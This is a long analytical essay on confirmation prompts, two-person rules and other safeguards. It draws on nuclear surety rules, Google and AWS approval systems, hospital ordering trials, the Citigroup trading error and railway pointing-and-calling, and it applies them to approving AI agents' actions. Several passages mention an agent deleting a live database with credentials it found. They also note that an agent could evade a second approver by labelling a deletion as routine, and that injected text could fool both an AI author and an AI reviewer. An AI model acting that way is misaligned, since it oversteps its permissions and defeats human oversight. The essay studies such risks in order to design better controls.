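Keeping friction rare is also an organisational problem. Herley compares users' effort to a common pasture that villagers overgraze. Each new piece of advice may be useful by itself, but nobody is responsible for the total. tianpan.co describes how this can happen with agents. A confirmation step takes an engineer an afternoon to build, reassures the product manager and satisfies the compliance reviewer. None of these people has to answer it forty times a day, so they have little reason to leave it out.

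## The view that safeguards should not depend on attention

Supporters and critics of friction disagree about what goes on in the approver's mind. Security engineers have long tried instead to build safeguards that work even when the approver isn't thinking. By their standard, friction is worth having if it changes who can carry out an action or when the action takes effect.

Suppose the developer approves the forty-first request without reading it. If neither the developer nor the agent can delete a live database alone, `customers-2` is not deleted. If the company can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as Railway's customers now can, it has that long to notice the loss.

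### Two keys

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called dividing power in this way separation of privilege. They argued that a lock with two keys is more robust than one with a single key, because different people, organisations or programs can each keep a key. Once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

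"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement about whether the access is needed. Typed confirmation is much like a prescript. It gives the developer a chance to think, but the developer can still type the required name, and so can a thief using the developer's account. A second key held by a colleague would stop either of them from acting alone.

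The keys have to be separate in practice. If Railway had required two tokens for a deletion and PocketOS had kept both in the file its agent searched, the agent would have held both keys.

A safeguard must also cover every route to the action it protects against, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. Railway's original delay did not cover its API. The US National Security Agency may have had a similar gap. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that a 2016 audit found the agency had only partially implemented two-person access controls and did not consistently secure its server racks. Government Executive (2017), covering the same audit, lists two-person access to data centres and machine rooms among the steps the agency had completed. Even if those access controls were complete, an unsecured rack might let one person inside the room do damage alone.

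### The nuclear two-person rule

The US Air Force calls its version of the rule the "two-person concept". According to the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), its purpose is to minimise and detect opportunities for one person acting alone to do something incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a critical component. The rule applies in marked areas called no-lone zones.

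A commander first authorises the team members, and a supervisor verifies that each one qualifies. Members must be certified under a programme that vets people for reliability and trained in nuclear surety, the military's term for the safety, security and control of these weapons. They must also know the surety requirements of the task, be assigned to it, and be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure promptly. The team enforces the rule until it has secured the weapon or authorised people relieve the team. If one member starts to do something wrong, the other must immediately stop it and then report it.

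The second person is useful because they can detect a wrong act. Someone who doesn't know the procedure could watch a colleague sabotage a weapon without noticing anything wrong, so the Air Force doesn't count unqualified people as members of a two-person team. An unqualified visitor may enter a no-lone zone only for a specific task and with a full two-person team as escort. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team either.

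Under Air Force rules, a violation occurs when a lone individual in a no-lone zone has the chance to tamper with a weapon, and personnel must report it even if nothing seems to have happened. But a third team member may go out of sight into a lavatory inside the zone, as long as they cannot reach anything critical from there.

Physical barriers also prevent people from acting alone. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the launch keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time available. One approved method of storing critical components puts two padlocks, or one lock with two combinations, on every entrance so that nobody can get in alone. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without an authorised code.

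These locks can all stop a lone person even if nobody is alert. But two people who each turn a key without thinking can defeat a two-key lock, so the best-known example of this approach still relies partly on attention. The Air Force's instruction shows how it designs the safeguard but does not report how many wrong acts partners have caught.

Software approval rules are often less demanding. The colleague whom the developer wakes at night may have the right job title but know nothing about `customers-2`. Many approval systems would accept this colleague as the second approver, but by the Air Force's standard the developer would still be acting alone.

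### Multi-party authorisation

Google applies the same principle to the live systems that serve its users. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues call the practice multi-party authorisation in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020). They expect a second person to prevent some mistakes and to discourage insiders, who would risk discipline. An outside attacker would have to compromise another employee or disguise a harmful change well enough to pass review. Approvals also leave a record that helps investigators even if the approver barely looked at the request.

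Elsewhere in the book, Google describes how this works for a risky command, such as one that stops a program running in production:

1. The engineer sends the command to an intermediary program called the Tool Proxy, because the servers refuse direct connections outside emergencies.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to a group of administrators.
3. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a separate group of lead administrators.
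4. After approval, the proxy runs the command and returns the result.

The Tool Proxy is part of Google's Zero Touch Production project, which requires every change to production to be made by automation, validated beforehand by software, or made by a person through an audited emergency route. Much of this involves no approver. In *Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk, the Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) describe automated checks that block the shutdown of a service while it is handling users' traffic, and rate limits that keep a change from reaching every machine at once. A similar check could block the deletion of `customers-2` because an order arrived four seconds ago, whether or not the developer had noticed it.

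Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka explain that Google set criteria for outages the project might have affected, applied them to a sample of post-mortems (written reviews of what went wrong) and extrapolated to the rest. They put the savings well above the cost of adopting the project. The 13% is Google's own judgement of what its system would have done, not a comparison of outages before and after. It also covers the automation, checks and approvals together, so it does not isolate the second approver's contribution.

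Czapiński and Wolafka's argument for limiting who can act is easier to check. They suppose that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. In a team of 14, the chance of at least one such outage is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or just under 1.4%. With 100 teams, or 1,400 engineers, the chance is about 75%.

The same formula can compare the effect of adding an approver with that of giving fewer people access:

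| Who can act | Chance of at least one major outage |
|---|---|
| 1,400 engineers, each acting alone | 75% |
| 1,400, with an approver who catches 1 mistake in 10 | 72% |
| 1,400, with an approver who catches half | 50% |
| 1,400, with an approver who catches 9 in 10 | 13% |
| 140 engineers, each acting alone | 13% |

An inattentive approver hardly reduces the risk of accidents, whereas removing access from nine in ten engineers reduces it as much as an excellent approver would. This comparison overstates the benefit of removing access, because 140 people doing the work of 1,400 would presumably make more mistakes each. Google's solution is to automate most of the work. Czapiński and Wolafka accept that automation also makes mistakes, but argue that these are easier to fix than people's, because new engineers can repeat their predecessors' errors.

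Google has since tightened these controls. *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, describes replacing permanent access to sensitive roles with temporary access. An engineer gives a reason, another authorised person approves, and the access usually expires within a day. For its most security-critical services, Google requires a second person even in an emergency, except when it would otherwise lock itself out.

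Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar control to its customers. In April, AWS (2026) extended it to the import of root certificates, which determine what other certificates a payment system will trust. Customers can now require two or more people to approve an import before it takes effect, even if the requester already has permission to make it. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* explains that the system rejects a request that does not get enough approvals before it expires. This protects against approvers who never respond, but not against those who approve by reflex.

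Amazon also added mandatory peer review for access to production after a disputed incident in December 2025, when an AWS tool for tracking cloud spending went down in one region. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need the second approval that such changes would normally require. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). Its coding agent, Kiro, already asked for authorisation by default, but an engineer with excessive permissions could still approve an action alone. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the new rule covers access by agents.

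### The price of a second key

People who favour these controls accept that the controls make systems less available. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* advises against using the feature for operations that must happen immediately, or where the risk doesn't justify the overhead. Approvers also leave their jobs or lose interest, so AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends a test request every 90 days to check that they still respond. Google limits the burden by not requiring approval for harmless commands, such as those that list resource use.

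Somebody has to decide which actions are harmless. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five other agencies from the US and its allies issued guidance on AI agents. CyberScoop reports that the guidance calls for human sign-off on high-impact actions and makes system designers, not the agent, responsible for deciding which actions those are. If the agent could classify its own actions, it could avoid the second approver by labeling a deletion as routine.

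Requiring a second approver also doesn't stop two people who collude, and sometimes one person can pose as two. For example, an administrator who can reset a colleague's login could approve a request in the colleague's name. To prevent this, AWS (2026) began in February to email approvers a six-digit code that they must enter before their approval counts. Barrett and colleagues worry about attackers who break into many of a company's centrally managed computers at once and so control both the requester's machine and the approver's. For very risky operations, they suggest that the requester also confirm on a more secure phone, which protects against this attack but not against a dishonest requester.

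It is harder to define two parties when one of them is an agent. GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, treats a developer and GitHub's AI agent, Copilot, as one party. If a project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that users' own approval of Copilot's proposed change doesn't count and that another reviewer must approve it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's review count as a required approval, so the other reviewer may no longer have to be a person. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

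Saltzer and Schroeder allowed programs to hold keys. An AI reviewer never gets bored and could catch errors that a tired colleague would miss. But misleading text that fools the agent writing the change could also fool a reviewer built on a similar model, so a single deception might defeat both keys.

A more ordinary problem with two-person approval is deference. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". They recommend letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having an independent person audit a share of approvals. They conclude that the system has little value if people cannot say no.

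The second person must also understand the request. None of these documents measures how often second approvers catch errors, but Barrett and colleagues explain what makes their task easier. Approving someone's membership of a group with access to production means consenting to whatever that person later does, whereas the approver of one narrowly defined command knows much more precisely what will happen. Approving a whole unsupervised session for an agent is like approving group membership, while approving a request to delete `customers-2` is closer to approving a single command.

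Even a single command can mislead a careful reviewer. The command that emptied the database in Antipov's account looked like only a comparison, so a colleague who read it carefully might well have approved it.

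## Do confirmation steps catch wrong decisions or only slips?

Norman and Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes implies that confirmation steps should prevent some slips but very few mistakes. A developer can compare a request only with what they already intend or believe. If they wrongly think `customers-2` is unused, they will confirm its deletion, even if the software asks twice. In a case like Hawaii's false alert, someone who believes a missile is coming will answer "yes" whenever asked whether to send the warning.

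Confirmation can reveal a slip, but it may not always do so. Norman argued that people detect a slip only if they compare what they meant with what they did, at the right level. In one of his examples, a driver wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". The confused passenger asked what to do, and the driver kept repeating "window" through several rounds. Norman's explanation was that the driver was checking the pronunciation of the word, not the choice of word. A developer who retypes a database name can make the same mistake by checking the spelling against the prompt without asking whether this is the database they wanted to delete.

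The levels can also differ because the agent chose what to delete. Suppose the developer told the agent to clear out old test data, and the agent asks to delete `customers-2`. The developer has to know what `customers-2` contains to judge whether the request fits the instruction. A developer who has never heard of it has no specific intention to compare the request with.

### Wrong-patient orders in hospitals

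Hospitals have run the closest thing to a direct test. A doctor who orders drugs or scans by computer can open the wrong patient's record and place the order there, much as a developer can pick the wrong database from a list. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians, who started about 900,000 ordering sessions, and reported it in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*.

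One group ordered as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a second group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to verify them. The third group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could use the order screen. The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing reduced them by about 40%. The margins of error are 2% to 28% for the click and 29% to 50% for typing, so typing very probably helped more.

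To count errors, Adelman and colleagues searched the records for a pattern they call retract-and-reorder, in which a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and then places it for a different patient within the next ten minutes. Of 223 such events they investigated, 170 were real wrong-patient orders. If the checks had no effect on the false positives, retyping prevented just over half of the real errors and the click prevented about a fifth.

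This measure detects slips much better than mistakes because it counts only errors that the clinician corrected within minutes. A clinician who firmly believes the wrong patient needs a drug would not cancel the order, so the error would not be counted. The trial is therefore good evidence that a check can prevent slips, but hardly any evidence about mistakes.

In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested an identity check with a short delay in five emergency departments. At the start of each session, clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% below its original level.

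The check lost less of its effect over two years than would be expected if every repeated check became an empty habit. But Green and colleagues did not assign clinicians to the check at random. The initial fall held up against a comparison group of inpatients, but other causes could more easily have affected the before-and-after comparison over two years. Like Adelman's trial, the study also missed any error that nobody corrected, a limitation noted in The Hospitalist.

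Clinicians looked at the dialog for 4.2 seconds on average, which added about two minutes to a shift. Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one counted error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or nearly 1,300 dialogs. Clinicians backed out of roughly one session in 200 because they had selected the wrong patient, which is about six sessions for each counted error prevented. Without the dialog, they might have noticed the rest of these mistakes before signing the order. They might also never have noticed them, in which case the dialog prevented more errors than the count suggests.

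Clinicians who reported having the wrong patient seem to have recognised the error quickly. They had looked at the dialog for 4.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 seconds for everyone else. One would expect this of a slip, since the person already knows the right answer.

The clearest evidence on the difference between slips and mistakes comes from interviews. In *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations* (Adelman, 2022), researchers phoned clinicians who had cancelled and replaced an order within the previous six hours. The researchers sorted the errors into execution errors, which include slips and memory lapses, and planning errors, which correspond to mistakes.

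| What was wrong with the order | Execution errors | Who caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 97% | The clinician who placed the order, in 93% of cases |
| Choice between scheduled and as-needed doses | 70% | The clinician who placed the order, in 58% of cases |
| Dose, frequency or route | 31–38% | Pharmacists and other clinicians, in a substantial share of cases |

Most of the errors in dose, frequency or route arose because clinicians had not adjusted the order for the patient's weight, age, laboratory results or other conditions. They had ordered what they meant to order, so rereading it would have given them little reason to stop. Retyping the patient's initials would not have helped either, because they had the right patient. Pharmacists could catch these errors because they checked the order against something other than what the clinician intended.

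Researchers interviewed only clinicians they could reach by phone during office hours, and the interviews covered only orders that somebody caught. Some clinicians may also have preferred admitting a misclick to admitting a gap in their knowledge. But these weaknesses applied to every type of error, so they do not easily explain why clinicians caught their own wrong-patient orders so much more often.

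### Why typing a name beats clicking

*Human Error*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Alberta, includes a joke in which a user asks to remove a file called "masterpiece". The system asks whether they are sure, then asks "really?", and they say yes both times. The system removes the file, and the user says "oops". Neither question mentions the file, so the user confirms only that they want to remove something.

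Typed confirmation requires the developer to enter the target's name, so they have to attend to it at least briefly. This is probably also why retyping remained so effective in the pop-up experiments on habituation.

A stronger version makes people supply the details from memory. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes one at a hospital in the Bronx, where clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth before ordering. If the entry did not match the open record, they could try again in case they had mistyped, but a second mismatch blocked the order. If a clinician has one patient in mind but another patient's record open, the details they type will not match the record, so the software can catch the slip even if the clinician does not.

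Wrong-patient orders in the department fell by 35%, from about six a week to four. The pilot was not randomised, and it lasted only eight weeks, so the later figure is based on about 32 events. Some staff reported noticing they had the wrong patient before they typed anything, which suggests that being asked was enough to make them notice. The check initially added about six seconds to each ordering session.

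Software for deleting things usually does the opposite. It displays `customers-2` and requires the developer to type that name. A developer who meant to delete `customers-1` but selected `customers-2` can copy the displayed name and pass the check, because the prompt and the answer both come from the same wrong choice. Disabling paste would restore the brief attention that typing requires, but the developer could still copy the wrong name by eye. Asking "Which database do you want to delete?" without displaying the name would test intention better, though developers would resent having to recall forty-character names.

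Names also matter. `customers-1` and `customers-2` differ by one character, so a developer can type most of the name without thinking about the part that distinguishes them. Hospitals had the same problem with newborns, whose records often carried names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". Columbia University reports that when one neonatal intensive care unit switched to names based on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. Renaming the live database `live-orders` might protect it about as well as a dialog would, without slowing down deletions.

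Photographs offer a similar benefit. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that the odds of a wrong-patient event in a children's hospital system were 40% lower when the record included the patient's photograph. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covered more than 2.5 million orders, also found significantly fewer errors with photographs, at no extra time for clinicians. These studies were observational, so patients with photographs may have differed from the others in ways that affected the error rate. Still, the reduction was as large as the one from retyping and took no added effort, so retyping may work mainly by drawing attention to who the patient is. If so, a display that is hard to overlook may have the same effect.

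The trial by Adelman and colleagues cannot settle this, because retyping took more effort than clicking, took longer, and could fail if the clinician typed the wrong details. Any of these differences might explain the larger benefit. For the developer, the closest equivalent to retyping would be a prompt that requires them to identify the database before they can continue.

None of these checks corrects a wrong belief about the named thing. The developer who thinks `customers-2` is unused can still recall its name correctly. Typing the name can also fail to catch a mistake about which server the developer is working on. If the test and live servers both contain a database called `customers`, a developer who means to delete the test copy but is in the live server's window will type the correct name and delete the live data. To catch this, the prompt would also need to ask for the server's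 name. The developer might then type "test" and discover the error.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The software treated this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700, and created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

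Typing the number in the wrong field was a slip. The trader then checked the order by looking at a faulty field, which normally showed the basket's value, calculated as the quantity multiplied by the index price. Because a data feed was unavailable, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields showed the correct total. The slip had now led to something much closer to a mistake, because the trader had a false belief about the order and some apparent evidence for it.

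A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and large investment firms, counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list. A warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom, but it gave no figure because the software lacked the market data to calculate one.

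The hard blocks applied to individual stocks and cancelled any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They removed 58 of the 349 orders. A final confirmation then displayed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Safeguard, in order | Did it need the trader to notice something? | Amount it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's own check of the value field | Yes | None |
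| Soft warnings in the pop-up | Yes | None |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | No | $248 billion |
| Final confirmation of the total | Yes | None |
| Rejections because of missing data and closed markets | No | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | No | $163 billion |
| Trader's cancellation, 14 minutes after the pop-up | Yes | The rest, apart from $1.4 billion already sold |

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million for failures in its controls.

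The final confirmation is the hardest part to reconcile with the view that friction makes people reconsider. It displayed a value more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, a mismatch that a confirmation should reveal. But the trader had already seen a reassuring number and dismissed hundreds of warnings. The PRA also describes a November 2020 incident in which a trader on the same desk closed a warning and explained that such pop-ups appeared frequently.

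Requiring the trader to type the intended value from memory might have worked better, because $58 million would not have matched $196 billion. Retyping the displayed total would at least have made the trader look at its length, while typing "confirm" would probably have changed nothing.

The more reliable remedy was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled every order in the basket before any reached the market. Citigroup added one to the London system 11 days after the incident.

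A hard block works against both slips and mistakes, because it does not depend on what the trader believes. But it can only enforce limits on things that can be measured. A trader who sold $58 million of shares after wrongly concluding that a client had asked for it would have stayed within the new limit. Likewise, a rule against deleting databases with recent orders would not protect an inactive archive that the company is legally required to keep.

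One disaster also cannot show how often confirmations fail, because regulators investigate orders that reach the market, and the public rarely hears about traders who read a pop-up and cancel. The case does show that even a prompt containing the right figure can fail to catch a slip.

### Information that contradicts the approver

The trader eventually discovered the error by looking at a different system, which measured the desk's exposure to the market. The trader expected a position of just over $1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but the system showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, and growing quickly. This system reflected trades that had happened, whereas the faulty value field had only returned the trader's own number with a minus sign.

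To expose a mistake, a prompt needs new information from a source independent of the agent. If the agent wrongly describes `customers-2` as "unused test data", repeating that description in the prompt will only reinforce the developer's error. The prompt should instead show the time of the last order, taken directly from the database.

The fact must also address the developer's specific mistaken belief. Suppose they know that `customers-2` is live but think there is a complete backup. They would learn nothing new from the time of the last order, while the line "last successful backup: never" might stop them. Designers cannot anticipate every false belief, but showing recent activity, backups and the systems that depend on the database would address many of the harmful ones.

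*Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) tested prompts based on this idea at two American health systems. When a clinician ordered a study drug for a patient whose record listed no condition the drug treats, the software asked for a diagnosis. A missing diagnosis could mean that the clinician had chosen the wrong patient or drug.

After the alerts began, the rate at which clinicians abandoned an unsigned order and then placed the same order for another patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. The rate at which they abandoned an order for one drug and then ordered a similarly named drug for the same patient rose from 280 to 373. Lambert interprets the increases as errors that clinicians caught because the alert drew their attention to the patient's condition.

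That interpretation is reasonable, but Lambert also expected clinicians to sign and then retract fewer wrong-patient orders, and they did not. The method again counted errors that clinicians recognised within minutes. Many were probably slips, although somebody who confuses two similar drug names may have made a mistake rather than a slip. The study therefore provides only suggestive evidence on whether new information changes a settled belief.

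It also shows how often a well-chosen fact can raise a false alarm. Clinicians added about 45,000 more diagnoses per 100,000 orders than before, but abandoned only about 210 more orders of the kinds Lambert counted. In most cases, the order was presumably fine and the record was incomplete. Clinicians who reviewed the added diagnoses judged 10% to 12% of them inaccurate, so some people may have entered a diagnosis just to clear the alert. A warning that `customers-2` received an order four seconds ago should be more persuasive, because an unused database has no ordinary reason to receive orders.

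Even a clear contradiction may not stop an approver who has an explanation for it. Some people noticed the misspelled publisher's name but trusted their antivirus software. Similarly, a developer might assume that the recent order came from an automated test. A link to the order, with a real customer's name and payment, would make that assumption harder to keep.

Information can also help before anyone has committed to a decision. Adelman suggests that software could prevent some planning errors by filling in laboratory results and calculating doses from a patient's weight, rather than leaving clinicians to find the errors afterwards. The equivalent for the developer would be a list of databases, with the date each was last used, shown before the agent proposes which one to delete.

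The hospital trials support using friction to catch slips, especially when people have to identify the target themselves. The evidence on wrong decisions is thinner, but it points towards safeguards that don't rely on the approver reconsidering, such as a hard limit or a check by someone with information the approver lacks.

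## Do spoken and gestured checks keep attention on the task?

The hospital checks seemed to work best when clinicians had to supply the patient's details themselves. Japanese railway workers follow a similar principle, and they repeat their check so often that any habituation should be noticeable.

The routine is called pointing and calling. The biomedical engineering society IEEE EMBS breaks it into four parts: the worker looks at something, points at it, says aloud what it shows, and hears their own voice. When a driver passes a sign for a speed limit 500 metres ahead, they point at it and say, "Limit 65 Distance 500." When leaving a station, the driver points at the timetable and reads out the departure time to the second.

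Japan's labour ministry teaches a fuller version in a safety manual for care facilities. The worker points at the object with an outstretched arm and names it, then raises the hand to the ear and considers whether everything is in order before swinging the hand down and saying "yoshi" ("good"). The manual calls the moment when the hand is raised a pause. It suggests touching the object in silence where loud voices would disturb residents.

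Conductors on the New York City subway point at a striped board on the platform, without speaking, before they open the doors. The board is in front of them only if the train has stopped in the right place.

### Where the 85% figure comes from

People who recommend pointing and calling often say it cuts errors by almost 85%, a figure from a 1994 laboratory experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. According to the labour ministry's manual, participants pressed the wrong button 2.38% of the time when they neither pointed nor called, 1.0% when they only called, 0.75% when they only pointed, and 0.38% when they did both, a reduction of 84%. Each action seems to add to the other's effect. If the two had reduced errors independently, the rate with both would have been about 0.32%, close to the measured 0.38%.

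The figures appear to come from Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*. They based their first experiment on one from 1965, in which participants responded to one of five visual signals shown in random order. In a second experiment, pointing and calling also reduced errors in which people reacted to an improper signal.

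The experiment is good evidence about slips in a quick, simple task, where participants knew which button was right but sometimes pressed another. They did not have to judge whether the signal itself was wrong, and the experiment did not measure railway accidents or what happens after people have repeated the check many times.

The 84% reduction is also from an unusually high error rate. At one wrong press in 42, a hundred checks prevent two errors. Somebody who errs once in 10,000 actions would need nearly 12,000 checks to prevent one error, even if the percentage held. That many checks could still be worthwhile on a railway. In *Pointing and Calling*, a railway worker recalls a timing error of one minute, which the driver noticed in time to avoid leaving early. The worker points out that on a single-line section, the same error could have caused a collision with an oncoming train.

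### Which parts of the ritual matter

Haga (2007), in *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement*, reviewed the usual explanations of how pointing helps and found data for only one, that the gesture delays a hasty response. Haga therefore tested another explanation, that pointing directs the eyes.

Twenty students wearing eye trackers compared two shapes. The first appeared briefly in one of six boxes to the left or right, and the second in the centre. Ten had to point at everything that appeared. Their gaze reached the first shape in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the students who kept still, and they looked at it for longer.

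The extra looking made no difference to the answers. Both groups were right at least 97% of the time, which Haga had expected because he had made the task easy enough to do without looking closely. He had also put a small gap in the last triangle and predicted that the pointers would notice it more often. Pointing did draw their eyes to the triangle, but only three of them noticed the gap, compared with two in the other group.

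The railway institute has tested five explanations separately. Japan's transport ministry (2010) described the results in its safety newsletter:

| Proposed reason | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing focuses attention | Count scattered dots | More accurate with pointing |
| Calling helps memory | Recall the colour of an earlier signal | Better for one signal back, worse for three back |
| Hearing oneself exposes errors | Press for a black circle but not for a rare white one | Fewer wrong presses with calling |
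| Movement and speech keep people alert | Watch for a rare signal for an hour | Fewer errors with a small gesture and moderate voice, more with a straight arm and loud voice |
| The gesture slows people down | Pick the larger of two digits, by value or by printed size | Fewer errors with pointing, but a one-second wait did about as well |

Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013), in *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, also report confirming five functions in five experiments.

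The last result casts doubt on whether the gesture itself helps, since the whole benefit for that task might come from the extra second. But the researchers had people direct their attention to the task during that second, whereas a developer can spend a forced delay reading email.

The researchers think that shouting with a straight arm tired people during the hour-long watch and made them check less carefully. More effort per check is therefore not always better, particularly when checks are frequent.

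Experiments that test thinking rather than looking have given weaker support. In *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes*, Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013) had 20 people judge pairs of digits by one of three rules, with a cue before each pair to show which rule applied. When the rule kept changing, people who pointed at the cue and called it out responded to the digits faster but no more accurately, and an approver needs accuracy rather than speed. The researchers conclude that the check helps people retrieve the right rule from memory, which is plausible.

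IEEE EMBS also describes a driving-simulator experiment in which blood flow in the front of the brain rose most when people both pointed and called. The experiment had five participants and did not test whether the extra brain activity prevented errors.

### Read-back

One person can do pointing and calling alone. In read-back, the receiver of a message repeats it and the sender listens for errors. Pilots read back instructions from air traffic controllers, and hospital staff read back urgent test results that a laboratory phones in. If a nurse hears "fifteen" as "fifty" and says "fifty", the laboratory worker can correct the error at once.

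Read-back corrects a misheard number only if the sender listens to the repetition. A laboratory worker who has already turned to the next result may answer "yes" when the wrong number is read back, and both people will then believe they have checked it. Read-back also cannot correct a sender who had the wrong number in mind, because an accurate repetition will match what they meant to say.

Railways call read-back "talk-back". Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues (2019), in *Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk*, note that the practice was well known but that nobody had confirmed its effect. They found in an experiment that talk-back and a related practice, confirmation talk, could each halve the rate of communication errors. This is a single result from a conference poster. If it is about right, read-back is worth having, but about half the errors would still occur.

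Some of those errors may come from ambiguous wording, which two people can repeat accurately and still understand differently. *Learning Method of Communication Error Prevention* (Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of railway accident reports, recommended teaching staff to recognise ambiguous expressions as well as to repeat messages.

The 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on a foggy runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people, shows how much can depend on the listener. According to the transport ministry, the KLM crew received approval for their route and thought it included permission to take off. The controller told them to wait, but at the same moment the Pan American crew warned that they were still on the runway, so the KLM crew could hardly hear the instruction. The controller then asked the Pan American crew to report when they had left the runway, and they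 said they would. KLM's flight engineer heard this and asked whether the other aircraft might still be there. The captain said it was fine and carried on.

The Pan American crew's read-back was correct and gave the KLM crew the fact they needed, but the KLM captain discounted it because of a belief he already held.

A permission prompt resembles a read-back in which the developer is the sender, because the agent repeats its interpretation of the developer's instruction. In a read-back, the receiver has to hear the message to repeat it, but the sender only has to object if the repetition is wrong, and a sender who has stopped listening won't object. The usual prompt therefore gives the developer the part of the read-back that is easiest to do without thinking.

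### Saying something that could be wrong

A driver who calls out "Limit 65 Distance 500" has to say different words at the next sign, and will probably get them wrong without reading it, whereas "Allow" is the same word whatever the agent proposes. The driver also takes the words from the sign itself, while a developer who retypes a database name copies it from the prompt.

Spoken checks lose this advantage when the words are too general. The transport ministry describes a Boeing 737 with 133 people on board that was approaching Akita airport, in northern Japan, in rain. About 14 kilometres out, the co-pilot called that the runway was in sight and the captain responded, but neither could tell the runway from the taxiway parallel to it. The captain wondered why lights that should have been right beside the runway were some distance away, but trusted a cockpit display that happened to point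 towards the taxiway. They landed on the taxiway, and nobody was hurt.

Both pilots had taken part in the spoken check, and they could say "runway in sight" as easily about the taxiway as about the runway. They would have had more trouble making the call if it had required them to name something only the runway had, such as the lights beside it.

Workers in industrial plants point at the written work order, at the control they are about to operate, and at the control again afterwards. Takahashi and Haga, in a study of pointing and memory, cite a 1999 objection by Tsukada and colleagues that earlier experiments could explain why pointing at the control helps but had not shown that pointing at the work order does. A permission prompt is more like a work order than a control, so the evidence from those experiments may not apply to it. An approver might read the prompt aloud correctly and learn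 only what the agent had proposed.

A closer equivalent of pointing at the sign would be to make the developer open `customers-2` and enter the time of its last order. The answer would differ each time and come from the database, so this check might catch some mistakes as well as slips, but none of these experiments tested that.

### When the arm keeps moving

The ritual can become automatic too. In a bachelor's thesis at Osaka University, Kajita (2017) found that pointing and calling still reduced errors under time pressure. In a second experiment, Kajita recorded each part of the check separately: pointing, calling, and turning to look properly at the text. Without time pressure, people got faster but left nothing out. Under pressure, they kept pointing and calling to the end, but later in the task they began to skip turning to look at the text.

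This is a worrying part to lose, and the hardest for anyone else to see. IEEE EMBS lists as an advantage of the method that a supervisor can easily confirm that a worker has seen the signal, but the supervisor can observe only the worker's arm and voice. The voice is better evidence because the supervisor can hear the error if a driver calls "65" at a sign for 55.

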